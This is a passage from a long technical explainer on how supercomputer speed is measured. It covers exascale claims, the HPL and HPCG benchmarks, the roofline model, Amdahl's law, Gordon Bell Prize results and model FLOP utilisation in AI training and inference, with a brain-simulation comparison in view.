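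Even with the precision corrected, a pool of computers is not equivalent to a supercomputer of the same total speed. A volunteer's computer contacts the Folding@home servers only at the beginning and end of each piece of work, which takes from tens of minutes to a few days. This suits protein simulation, because scientists can divide it into many independent runs. A brain simulation would not work on such a network, because a spike in one part of the brain has to affect neurons in other parts within milliseconds.

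The claim to be first is also wrong by its own standard, which counts separate computers as one machine and adds up their speeds. The 500 machines on the November 2019 TOP500 list already had a combined HPL performance of 1.65 exaFLOP/s.

### Exascale as a speed-up of real programs

The US Department of Energy, which owns Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, also defined exascale by how much scientific work applications could do. Its Exascale Computing Project prepared scientific software for these machines from 2016 to 2024. The main performance target was for applications to do 50 times as much work in a given time as on the department's earlier machines, which ran at roughly 20 petaFLOP/s. Fifty times 20 petaFLOP/s is one exaFLOP/s, so the target applied the hardware threshold to scientific output.

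The project selected eleven applications for this test, including programs for climate, earthquakes, nuclear reactors and the structure of the universe. Each team defined a "figure of merit", a measure of how much scientific work the program completes per second. In a particle simulation, this could be the number of particles multiplied by the number of time steps completed per second. At least half of the applications had to reach a 50-fold improvement.

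The project met this target, and some programs far exceeded it. WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, ran about 500 times as fast as the code it replaced. Faster hardware accounts for only part of that gain, because the developers also rewrote the software.

A program can pass this test while running at a small fraction of an exaFLOP/s if it ran at a similarly small fraction of the older machine's peak, so the result cannot be divided by a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Unlike HPL, the test does show whether scientists can get more work out of the new machine. The corresponding measure for brain simulation would be how large and detailed a network the machine can run, and how quickly.

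### Machines missing from the list

Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, so the list covers only machines that "happened to submit" results (The Next Platform, *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, 2025). The first exascale machine on the list may therefore not be the first exascale machine overall.

The gap between peak and sustained performance matters most for the Chinese machines. In October 2021, The Next Platform reported that two supercomputers in China had passed an exaFLOP/s on Linpack. It put both at around 1.3 exaFLOP/s peak and 1.05 sustained, according to Data Center Dynamics. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* cites an unnamed source who dated both runs to March 2021, which would put them more than a year ahead of Frontier.

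Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* notes that a Linpack score is by definition an FP64 score, so these machines nominally meet the same standard as Frontier. But nobody outside China can check the scores. The operators published neither the matrix size nor the running time, and later accounts differ slightly. FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500* reports that the supercomputing analyst David Kahaner gave the same figures for OceanLight, one of the two machines, but an estimated peak of 1.7 exaFLOP/s for the other, Tianhe-3. In South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, Dongarra said that without benchmark runs the machines' performance "remains a mystery".

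China probably had at least one exascale machine before Frontier, and insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) acknowledged this objection on the day Frontier's score came out. But there is very little evidence for the specific figure of 1.05 exaFLOP/s, and it should not be used in a calculation as though it were an Rmax.

The number of Chinese systems on the TOP500 list has not recovered with LineShine's entry. China had 226 systems on the list in June 2020, 173 in June 2022 and, according to TOP500, 46 in June 2025. The November 2026 list has 18, compared with 163 for the United States. TOP500 (2026) notes that no big Chinese system other than LineShine has appeared.

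The largest AI clusters are also mostly missing from the list, because their owners have little to gain from an HPL score and a full run occupies the whole machine for hours, on top of the time engineers spend tuning it. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls running HPL "a distraction" for private clusters. Microsoft's Eagle, part of its Azure cloud, is an exception. It scored 561 petaFLOP/s in FP64 and is seventh on the current list.

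Eagle's score gives a rough idea of what the others could do. Its 2,073,600 listed cores correspond to 1,800 nodes, each with 96 CPU cores and eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, if each GPU's 132 processing blocks count as cores. That makes 14,400 GPUs, so Eagle scored about 39 teraFLOP/s per GPU on HPL. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI said its Colossus cluster had 100,000 H100s. At Eagle's rate per GPU, Colossus would have scored 3.9 exaFLOP/s, well above LineShine's score. A cluster that large would lose some efficiency, but its score could be 40% lower and still rank first.

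AI developers usually quote the much higher low-precision rate. An H100 has a peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16, so 100,000 of them have a theoretical peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s, or 100 exaFLOP/s. Companies have built larger clusters, so 10^20 FLOP/s is a safe lower bound for the FP16 peak of the largest cluster in 2026. FP64 performance has not necessarily grown at the same rate. Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU has about half the native FP64 matrix speed of the H100's generation, so a cluster could be much faster than LineShine for AI work and still rank below it on HPL.

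### The claims side by side

All rates are in exaFLOP/s, except that Oak Ridge counted Summit's in exaops.

| Claim | Date | Precision | Program | Measured or rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 1.88 and later 2.36 | 2018 | Mixed FP16 and FP32 | CoMet (genomics) | Measured; 2.36 is the highest rate reached |
| Folding@home, 1.01 | 2020 | Mainly FP32 | Protein simulations on separate computers | Estimated from a count of devices |
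| Fugaku, more than 1 | June 2020 | FP32 or lower | None | Rated |
| Fugaku, 1.421 | June 2020 | Mixed | HPL-AI | Measured |
| OceanLight and Tianhe-3, about 1.05 each | March 2021, reported in October | FP64, if the reports are right | HPL | Reportedly measured, never published |
| Frontier, 1.102 | June 2022 | FP64 | HPL | Measured |
| Exascale Computing Project, 50-fold speed-up | Ended 2024 | Whatever each program needs | At least half of eleven scientific applications | Measured as work per second |
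| Aurora, 1.012 | June 2024 | FP64 | HPL | Measured |
| El Capitan, 1.742 | November 2024 | FP64 | HPL | Measured |
| JUPITER Booster, 1.000 | November 2025 | FP64 | HPL | Measured |
| LineShine, 2.198 | June 2026 | FP64 | HPL | Measured |
| A cluster of 100,000 H100 GPUs, about 100 | 2024 | FP16 | None | Rated |

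## Finding what holds a program below peak

LineShine runs HPL at 80% of its peak and HPCG at 0.8%. The hardware is the same, so the hundredfold difference comes from the programs.

Engineers diagnosing a slow program usually check first for waits on memory, the most common cause. They then check for waits on the network, uneven work among the nodes, steps that must run on a single processor, and arithmetic that does not suit the processor's fastest units. *ScalSALE* (2022), a paper on a supercomputer benchmark, sorts scientific programs by their usual bottleneck, but notes that most applications have several because they combine different kinds of work.

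### Waiting for memory

Suppose a program adds two lists of a billion FP64 numbers and stores the results in a third. One LineShine node, at its peak of 120.6 teraFLOP/s, could do the billion additions in about 8 microseconds. But the program also has to move 24 gigabytes to and from memory, which takes 3 milliseconds at the node's 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic units are idle 99.7% of the time, so adding more of them would not make the program faster.

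What matters here is the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Suppose a program performs W operations and moves Q bytes, on a machine with peak P and memory bandwidth B. The arithmetic takes at least W/P seconds and the data movement at least Q/B seconds. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the program cannot finish before the slower one does. Dividing W by the longer time gives the highest rate the program can reach:

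attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of P and (W/Q) × B

W/Q is the arithmetic intensity, so a program's limit is the lower of the peak and its intensity times the memory bandwidth. Engineers call this the roofline model because a graph of the limit against intensity slopes upward and then runs flat at the peak. The slope meets the flat line at the ridge point, where the intensity is P/B. *Roofline Performance Model*, a guide from the US supercomputing centre NERSC, also calls this value the "machine balance". A program with an intensity below the ridge point is memory-bound, and one above it is compute-bound.

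For a LineShine node, the ridge is at 120.6 ÷ 8, or about 15 FLOP per byte. Multiplying a sparse matrix by a list of numbers does far fewer FLOP per byte. For each non-zero entry, the program reads an 8-byte value and a 4-byte column number, then does one multiplication and one addition. That is 2 FLOP per 12 bytes, even if everything else the program needs is already in cache. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the node to (2/12) × 8 × 10^12, or about 1.3 teraFLOP/s, which is 1.1% of its peak.

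The same calculation for other common operations gives:

| Operation | FLOP per byte | Limit on one LineShine node | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a multiple of one list to another | 0.08 | 0.7 teraFLOP/s | 0.6% |
| Sparse matrix times a list | 0.17 | 1.3 teraFLOP/s | 1.1% |
| Simple heat-flow update on a 3D grid | 0.33 | 2.7 teraFLOP/s | 2.2% |
| Multiplying dense blocks 256 numbers wide | 32 | 120.6 teraFLOP/s | 100% |

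These limits assume that the data are in the node's 64 gigabytes of fast memory. The slower memory delivers about 0.5 terabytes per second per node, which raises the ridge to about 240 FLOP per byte and cuts the limit for the sparse product to less than 0.1% of peak. Dense multiplication can still avoid this bandwidth limit, because bigger blocks raise its intensity, and blocks about 2,000 numbers wide are enough. This helps to explain how LineShine ran HPL so well with most of the matrix in slower memory.

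The roofline gives an upper bound on a program's speed, so it can also rule out memory bandwidth as the bottleneck. If a program's bandwidth limit is 1.3 teraFLOP/s and an engineer measures it at 1.2, only faster memory or a rewrite that moves less data will help much. If it runs at 0.2, something other than memory bandwidth is slowing it down.

### Waiting for the network

A program spread over many nodes has a second roofline, set by network bandwidth instead of memory bandwidth. Each LineShine node has 1.6 terabits per second of network bandwidth, or 200 gigabytes per second, so a program needs to do about 600 FLOP for every byte it sends to keep the network from slowing it down.

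The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which breaks a signal or a field into waves of different frequencies, runs well below peak. A three-dimensional FFT on a grid with 8,192 points along each side takes about 195 FLOP per point. If the program divides the grid among thousands of nodes, it normally has to redistribute all the data twice, sending 32 bytes per point. At about 6 FLOP per byte sent, the network limits each node to 1.2 teraFLOP/s, or 1% of peak. *Performance, Efficiency, and Effectiveness of Supercomputers* (Leland, Rajan and colleagues, 2016), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, found that FFTs on large machines typically ran below 1% of peak for this reason.

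Many physical simulations send much less, because each node handles a block of space and exchanges only the cells on its surface. In a block of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, about 6% are on the surface. Spreading the same simulation over more nodes makes the blocks smaller. If they shrink to 10 × 10 × 10, nearly half the cells are on the surface, and the nodes spend far more of their time communicating.

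Delay matters as well as bandwidth. A message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross one hop of LineShine's network, and a node could do about 130 million operations in that time. Small messages also waste bandwidth. According to Feng and colleagues, network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, and the messages that carry spikes in a brain simulation are usually much smaller.

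### Uneven load and synchronisation

Most simulations advance in steps, and no node can start the next step until the others have sent it their results. Each step therefore takes as long as its slowest node. If 999 nodes finish a step in one second and the last takes a second and a half, the others are idle for a third of the time.

A program can fall below peak when some of its tasks take longer than others. Dongarra describes a drug-screening program on LineShine that combines quick AI predictions with much slower physical simulations. Its developers let the two kinds of task run independently, so nodes with quick tasks do not have to wait for the slow ones.

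Small interruptions can have a similar effect, even if every node has the same amount of work. Suppose the operating system interrupts each node once a second, at a random moment, for a tenth of a millisecond. A single node loses only 0.01% of its time. But if 22,680 nodes have to finish every one-millisecond step together, it interrupts about 23 of them in a typical step, so nearly every step takes 10% longer. LineShine's designers isolated the operating system's background work from users' programs to reduce this problem.

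Some steps require every node to have the same number, such as the sum of a value from each node. To compute the sum, a program typically adds the values in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. With 22,680 nodes this takes 15 rounds, or at least 16 microseconds on LineShine, however fast the processors are.

### Serial parts

Some parts of a program cannot be divided among processors at all, such as a decision that depends on everything before it. Amdahl's law gives the cost. If a fraction s of the work is serial and N nodes share the rest equally, the program speeds up by a factor of

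1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 0.1% of the work is serial, the program runs about 958 times as fast on all 22,680 of LineShine's nodes as on one. That is 4.2% of what the nodes could do separately. An infinite number of nodes would raise the speed-up only to 1,000.

Amdahl's law describes a problem of fixed size, but scientists with a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem. Leland and colleagues give this as the reason early critics of parallel computing were wrong to conclude from the law that very large machines would be useless. Suppose a job on one node takes 1 second of serial work and 999 seconds of parallel work. If the parallel work grows 22,680-fold and the serial part stays the same, the whole machine finishes the larger job in the same 1,000 seconds, and its nodes are busy 99.9% of the time.

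Simulating a brain at a given level of detail, however, is a problem of fixed size. Modellers can use a larger machine to add detail, but Amdahl's law still limits how much faster it can run the same model.

### Operations that do not fit the hardware

Even if the data arrive on time, a program reaches peak only if its arithmetic suits the units that the peak is based on. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026), a paper on simulating magnetic materials, confirms that LineShine's peak is based on its matrix units.

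A matrix unit reaches its 128 operations per cycle only when it has two full rows of eight numbers to combine. When a program multiplies a matrix by a single list of numbers, it uses only one position in the second row, so at most an eighth of the unit's work is useful. A program that handles one number at a time does at most two operations per instruction, a multiplication and an addition. At one instruction per cycle, it would run at 1.6% of peak at most.

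Branches in a program also waste arithmetic. If half the numbers in a vector need one formula and half need another, the vector unit typically computes both formulas for every number and discards half the results. Other programs do little floating-point arithmetic. *Double-precision FPUs in High-Performance Computing* (2018) describes one such program, a genomics code limited by the processor's integer units.

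Programmers can sometimes rearrange a computation to suit the hardware. Dongarra reports that grid updates on LineShine ran up to 4.1 times as fast when programmers recast them as matrix operations as when a compiler automatically adapted the code for the vector units.

### What HPCG measures

HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradients) runs into several of these problems at once. Like HPL, it solves a system of equations Ax = b, but its matrix is sparse. The equations resemble those for heat spreading through a solid block. Each unknown is the value at one point of a three-dimensional grid, and its equation involves only that point and the points around it, so each row of the matrix has about 25 non-zero entries, however large the grid is.

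HPCG does not eliminate unknowns one by one as HPL does. It starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. In each round, the program:

- multiplies the sparse matrix by a list of numbers, after each node has exchanged its surface values with up to 26 neighbours
- adds up products across the whole machine to decide how far to move the guess, which forces all the nodes to wait for one another
- updates the guess and the remaining error
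- sweeps through the grid, adjusting each point with the latest values of its neighbours, to make the next round more effective

The sweeps are hard to run in parallel because each adjustment depends on earlier ones. The program also repeats them on three coarser grids, each with an eighth as many points as the one before, so the nodes have less work to do between messages.

Dongarra also helped to design HPCG. In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems* (2013), Dongarra and Heroux wrote that HPL had predicted the performance of real applications well in the early 1990s but no longer did. Their example was Titan, then a leading US machine with both CPUs and GPUs. In its HPL run, the GPUs held all the data and did all the floating-point work, but scientists who moved their programs to Titan typically started by running them on the CPUs alone. Dongarra and Heroux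 shared Kramer's worry about the ranking's effect on buyers, and warned that the quickest way to reach an exaflop on HPL might produce a machine "very unattractive for our real applications".

They proposed HPCG as a second ranking to accompany HPL, not to replace it. The first list, in 2014, had 15 entries, and the list of November 2025 had 129, according to HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG Performance List announced at SC25* (2025). To keep the test realistic, the rules require an official run to last at least 30 minutes and allow entrants to reorder the matrix but not to compress it. The matrix is so regular that a program could store it in very little space and avoid most of the memory traffic, which few real programs could do.

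TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine at 22.00 petaFLOP/s. Spread over 22,680 nodes, that is 0.97 teraFLOP/s per node, or 0.8% of peak. The roofline limit for a sparse product, a simple calculation from two hardware figures, was 1.3 teraFLOP/s, or 1.1% of peak, which is about a third above the measured result. Part of the gap arises because the fast memory sustains only about 90% of its rated bandwidth, which lowers the limit to 1.2 teraFLOP/s. Waits on the network and the coarser grids probably account for much of the rest.

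The score also implies that the matrix was almost entirely in fast memory, because a node could not have sustained even 0.1 teraFLOP/s from the slower memory. Yet HPCG Benchmark's *FAQ* requires the problem to fill at least a quarter of main memory. A quarter of both kinds together would be 144 gigabytes per node, more than twice what the fast memory holds, so the organisers presumably counted only the fast memory. A sparse problem too large for the fast memory would run much more slowly on LineShine than its HPCG score suggests.

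Engineers accept such low rates because they care how soon a program finishes, and utilisation measures only how busy the hardware is. Leland and colleagues compare HPL's elimination, whose work grows as n^3, with the best methods for sparse problems, whose work grows only as n. For a million unknowns, elimination does about a trillion times as much work, so a sparse method running at 1% of peak finishes far sooner than elimination running at 90%.

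### Why Fugaku keeps up with the exascale machines

The HPCG ranking differs greatly from the HPL ranking. The table combines TOP500's scores with the shares of peak listed by the HPCG Benchmark project. AOBA-S and the current Earth Simulator are much smaller Japanese machines built from vector processors.

| Machine | HPL (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 0.8% |
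| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 0.7% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.3% |
| AOBA-S | 17 | 1.09 | 5.5% |
| Earth Simulator | 10 | 0.75 | 5.6% |

JUPITER Booster has no HPCG score. Aurora's score is misleadingly low because, according to Intel in 2024, the run used only 39% of the machine. The run reached about 0.7% of that part's peak, similar to Frontier's percentage.

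El Capitan's HPL score is four times Fugaku's, but its HPCG score is only 9% higher, and Frontier's HPCG score is lower than Fugaku's. Fugaku does well on HPCG because it has a lot of memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. Each of its 158,976 nodes has a peak of only 3.4 teraFLOP/s but can read about 1 terabyte per second from memory, which puts its ridge near 3 FLOP per byte. Together, the nodes can read about 163 petabytes per second, compared with roughly 125 for Frontier's GPUs and about 181 for LineShine's fast memory. The speed of a memory-bound program depends on these totals, and by that measure Fugaku is still one of the largest machines in the world.

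Vector machines take the same approach further. *Performance Evaluation of a Next-Generation SX-Aurora TSUBASA Vector Supercomputer* (2023) measured 4.43 teraFLOP/s of arithmetic and 1.79 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or about 2.5 FLOP per byte, on the type of processor used in AOBA-S.

Total bandwidth does not fully explain HPCG scores. El Capitan's chips have a combined bandwidth of nearly 240 petabytes per second, almost twice Frontier's, but its HPCG score is only 24% higher.

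### How memory fell behind arithmetic

Supercomputers used to have far more memory bandwidth per operation. The figures below use the FP64 peak and rated memory bandwidth of one processor or GPU.

| Machine | Year | Peak | Memory bandwidth | Bytes per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 160 megaFLOP/s | 640 megabytes/s | 4 |
| Earth Simulator (original) | 2002 | 8 gigaFLOP/s | 32 gigabytes/s | 4 |
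| K computer | 2011 | 128 gigaFLOP/s | 64 gigabytes/s | 0.5 |
| Fugaku | 2020 | 3.4 teraFLOP/s | 1 terabyte/s | 0.3 |
| Frontier | 2022 | 53 teraFLOP/s | 3.2 terabytes/s | 0.06 |
| LineShine | 2026 | 60.3 teraFLOP/s | 4 terabytes/s | 0.07 |

The ratio of memory bandwidth to peak performance fell by a factor of about 60 between the original Earth Simulator and LineShine. The Earth Simulator's ridge was at a quarter of a FLOP per byte, so memory bandwidth would have limited a sparse product to two-thirds of peak, compared with 1.1% on LineShine. The Earth Simulator was an expensive vector machine, and memory bandwidth had fallen behind peak sooner in ordinary processors. In the mid-2000s, AMD's dual-core Opteron could move a little under one byte per FLOP. Its four-core successor had more than four times the peak but the same memory bandwidth.

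Memory bandwidth has fallen relative to arithmetic speed mainly because chipmakers can add arithmetic units by shrinking transistors, while adding bandwidth takes more connections between the processor and its memory, which are expensive and use a lot of power. Stacking memory next to the processor, as Fugaku, Frontier and LineShine do, has slowed this decline but not reversed it.

The number of bytes a GPU can move per FLOP has recently risen in some models, partly because Nvidia has cut back on FP64 arithmetic. At FP64 peak, its H100 can move 0.05 bytes per FLOP and the newer B200 about 0.2. The share of peak reached on HPCG has also risen, from 0.5–1.0% on most H100 machines to 2.5–2.9% on B200 machines. Part of that increase comes from the B200's lower peak, so it doesn't mean that a B200 runs sparse problems several times as fast as an H100.

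### Is HPCG too pessimistic?

Critics of HPCG object that many programs reach a much higher fraction of peak than its score implies. Leland and colleagues measured HPCG at about 2% of peak on the Cielo supercomputer, while a set of well-tuned scientific codes reached 5–20% on a similar machine. Predictions of those codes' performance based on HPCG would have been too low by a factor of up to ten.

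HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL, STREAMS* calls HPL and HPCG "bookends", with HPL as an optimistic target and HPCG as a lower bound for many applications. Where a program falls between them depends mainly on its arithmetic intensity. On LineShine the two results differ by a factor of 100, so estimating the particular program's intensity would narrow a brain comparison much more than the two benchmarks do. HPCG is not a strict lower limit, since a program with worse communication or less regular memory access can run more slowly.

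There is also good evidence that most programs are at the memory-bound end. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) examined jobs on Perlmutter, a US machine with Nvidia GPUs, and found that 81% were to the left of the ridge point for FP64, with similar proportions for other precisions. Those jobs could not have reached peak even if everything else had gone perfectly. Memory bandwidth was not necessarily the actual bottleneck, because a job that spends its time waiting for the network can also have a low intensity. In the 2018 study of floating-point units, only six out of 20 small programs that imitate scientific applications appeared to be compute-bound.

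Bisbal (2022), in *HPCG benchmark, again*, a message to a mailing list on cluster computing, quotes another complaint, Massimiliano Fatica's view that HPCG "is all memory bandwidth". Fatica pointed to GPUs with almost no FP64 arithmetic that matched others with ten times as much. HPCG's designers reply that delays in memory and waits between nodes also affect the score. El Capitan's modest lead over Frontier supports them, but the roofline calculation for LineShine shows that memory bandwidth is the largest factor. This is an advantage for a brain comparison, because an HPCG score roughly measures the memory bandwidth a whole machine can actually use, which its peak and HPL score do not.

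## Choosing a realistic sustained rate for the workload

LineShine has run at 80% of peak on HPL, 59% on a quantum chemistry problem, 6% in a silicon simulation and 0.8% on HPCG. These rates vary so much that their average would be badly wrong for all four programs. The fraction of peak used to estimate a sustained rate has to come from measurements of programs similar to the one the machine would run.

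The kind of program usually affects the sustained rate more than the choice of machine does. LineShine would sustain about 1.6 exaFLOP/s on a program that reaches 59% of peak and 0.02 exaFLOP/s on one that reaches 0.8%, a factor of more than 70. The HPL scores of the five exascale machines differ by a factor of only 2.2.

### Record-breaking scientific programs

The Gordon Bell Prize is a good source of measurements for scientific programs. The Association for Computing Machinery awards it each year for outstanding work in high-performance computing. The entrants are experts who have tuned their programs heavily, so their results are close to the best that each kind of program can achieve.

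The 2024 winner, a program called EXESS, simulates how molecules move by calculating the forces on their atoms from quantum mechanics. It ran on 9,400 nodes of Frontier at 1.007 exaFLOP/s. Barca, who led the project, calls this the first run to pass one exaFLOP/s entirely in FP64 in the presentation *Breaking the Million-Electron and 1 EFLOP/s (FP64) Barriers* (2025). *Breaking the Exascale Barrier for the Electronic Structure Problem* (2022) had already reported about 1.1 exaFLOP/s for a related calculation, but in a mixture of FP16 and FP32.

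EXESS reached 59% of Frontier's peak, which was rated at 1.7 exaFLOP/s at the time. The same run would be 49% of the current rated peak of 2.056 exaFLOP/s.

According to Barca, most quantum chemistry programs run at between 0.1% and 10% of peak. EXESS does better for three main reasons:

- It cuts a large molecule or crystal into fragments and calculates the energy of each fragment, then adds corrections for nearby pairs and triples. The GPUs can work on different fragments independently, and the total work grows in proportion to the number of atoms instead of its fifth power.
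- It recasts the slowest parts of the calculation as dense matrix multiplications, which suit the hardware.
- It lets a fragment move on to the next time step as soon as its neighbours are ready, so the whole machine does not have to wait for the slowest fragment. This made a test on 1,024 nodes of another machine 40% faster.

The team needed new software to get these gains. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Game changing quantum chemistry calculations push new boundaries of exascale Frontier* (2024) explains that Barca wrote a program for machines like Frontier instead of adapting one designed for an earlier generation.

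The 2026 Gordon Bell Prize winner modelled the electrons in FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms in the enzyme that converts nitrogen into ammonia. *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* (Swayne, 2026) reports a sustained rate of 1.456 exaFLOP/s in FP64 on 20,480 of LineShine's nodes, which is 58.9% of those nodes' peak. The same rate would be 53% of the peak for all 22,680 nodes.

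The FeMoco program also reached 5.626 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision. Dividing that by the FP64 peak of the same nodes would give an impossible 228%. Their FP32 peak is also lower than the reported rate, at 4.94 exaFLOP/s based on the processor figures in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), so the program presumably did some arithmetic in even shorter formats.

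The table also includes a 2025 finalist and that year's winner. Argonne National Laboratory's *Advancing Quantum Many-Body GW Calculations on Exascale Supercomputing Platforms* (2025) describes the finalist, BerkeleyGW, which calculates how electrons in a material respond when they gain energy. A paper by BerkeleyGW's developers gives the rates.

| Program or problem | Prize | Machine | Precision | Sustained rate (exaFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
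|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXESS, molecules and crystals | 2024 winner | Frontier | FP64 | 1.007 | 59% |
| BerkeleyGW, excited electrons | 2025 finalist | Frontier | FP64 | 1.069, core kernel only | 59% |
| BerkeleyGW, excited electrons | 2025 finalist | Aurora | FP64 | 0.708, core kernel only | 49% |
| Tsunami forecasting | 2025 winner | El Capitan | – | Judged by time to solution | – |
| FeMoco | 2026 winner | LineShine | FP64 | 1.456 | 59% |
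| XLSDFT, silicon | 2026 finalist | LineShine | FP64 | 0.158 | 6.4% |
| XLSDFT, battery materials | 2026 finalist | LineShine | FP64 | 0.097 | 3.9% |

Even a well-written program may not reach the 59% of peak seen in the three results. On LineShine, reaching that share requires about 9 FLOP for every byte from fast memory, and many scientific problems allow far fewer.

XLSDFT is one of these. It calculates a material's properties from its electron density, a method called density functional theory. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* that the program alternates between grid updates and dense matrix multiplications. The grid updates perform about 0.97 FLOP per byte, so memory bandwidth limits them. The team made them three times as fast, but they still ran at only 5.25 teraFLOP/s per node, or 4% of peak. The matrix multiplications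 ran at about half of peak but took little of the time, and the whole solver averaged 6.4% of peak.

### Better algorithms at lower rates

XLSDFT set a record despite its low rate. In 2023, a program called DFT-FE ran a similar kind of calculation on Frontier at 0.66 exaFLOP/s, four times XLSDFT's rate. Each round of calculation took 8.6 minutes for 74,000 atoms with DFT-FE, compared with 1.2 minutes for 100 million atoms with XLSDFT.

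The work in conventional density functional theory grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so going from 74,000 atoms to 100 million would multiply it by more than two billion. Because conditions at each point in a material depend mainly on its surroundings, XLSDFT can divide the material into overlapping blocks and solve each one separately, which makes the work grow only in proportion to the number of atoms. The comparison favors XLSDFT somewhat, because its silicon crystal is a simpler material than the magnesium alloy in the DFT-FE run, but that could not account for a difference of this size.

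The 2025 winner gained even more from its algorithm. In *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale*, Henneking, Camier and colleagues (2025) wanted to use seabed pressure sensors to work out how an earthquake had moved the sea floor, and then forecast the tsunami. The usual method would take about 50 years on 512 GPUs to produce a single answer, but coastal towns need the forecast within minutes.

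The team relied on the physics being the same at every moment, so if the sea floor moves ten seconds later, the sensors record the same signal ten seconds later. One simulation per sensor is therefore enough to describe how waves reach that sensor. The team ran these simulations in advance, scaling the wave program up to the whole of El Capitan. When an earthquake happens, the program only has to combine the stored results with the new data, which takes 0.2 seconds on the same 512 GPUs. This is nearly ten billion times as fast, not counting the work done in advance. Better utilisation could not match this, since going from 1% of peak to 100% gains only a factor of 100.

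Some fields measure performance in units other than FLOP/s. 赵 (2026), in *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, reports that SD3, a Chinese weather model shortlisted for the Gordon Bell climate prize, simulated 205.7 days of global weather per day of computing. The model ran at a resolution of 1.5 kilometres on 24,576 accelerators. Forecasters can use this rate to judge what the machine can do, but converting it into a share of peak requires counting the model's operations.

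### Training AI models

AI developers usually report model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues introduced in *PaLM* (2022), a paper on a large Google language model:

MFU = operations the model needs ÷ (peak of all the chips × time)

The number of operations needed to train a language model is easy to estimate. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter (a number adjusted during training), or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

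DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published enough detail about its V3 model to work out GPU utilisation during training. The training report came out in December 2024, and Zhao, Deng and colleagues added measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Each GPU has a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI.

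- Operations needed: 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP
- Time: 54.2 days = 4.68 × 10^6 seconds
- Operations possible at peak: 2,048 × 989 × 10^12 × 4.68 × 10^6 = 9.48 × 10^24 FLOP
- MFU: 3.29 ÷ 9.48 = 35%

Zhao and colleagues report 39%, mainly because they also count attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter omits attention. They also give a figure of 44%, which includes comparisons with later tokens, even though the model never uses them. All these percentages are relative to the 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Relative to the FP8 peak, the 35% would be about 17%.

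Other published runs fall in a similar range. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 38–43% for its largest model, on up to 16,384 GPUs. Meta says it trained Llama 4 Scout, released a year later, on about 40 trillion tokens in 5 million GPU-hours. The model uses 17 billion parameters per token, which puts the run at 23% of the 16-bit peak. Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the companies with the strongest models, because those companies now rarely publish parameter counts or training times.

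Some developers report a higher number, hardware FLOP utilisation, which also counts repeated work. During training, a program needs the intermediate results of each layer twice, first to produce the output and later to work out how to adjust the model's parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many programs discard some and recalculate them when needed. A program that recalculates everything does about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. PaLM's hardware utilisation was 57.8% and its MFU was 46.2%. MFU is the right figure for a brain comparison, because the repeated operations only save memory and don't help the model learn more.

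### Running AI models

Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages that use the hardware very differently. The model first processes the user's prompt, many tokens at once. It then generates its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Generating text is slow because the chip has to read all the parameters in use from memory for every token. An Nvidia H100 can read 3.35 terabytes per second, so it takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes of a model with 8 billion two-byte parameters. The model can therefore generate at most about 210 tokens per second. At 2 FLOP per parameter, that is 3.35 teraFLOP/s, or 0.3% of the chip's 16-bit peak. This is the roofline limit for an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte.

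Serving many users at once raises utilisation. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everyone in the batch, so with 100 users it does 100 times as many operations for the same memory traffic. In principle, about 300 users could keep an H100's arithmetic units fully busy. In practice, the chip also has to read separate intermediate results for each user's conversation, and larger batches make each user wait longer.

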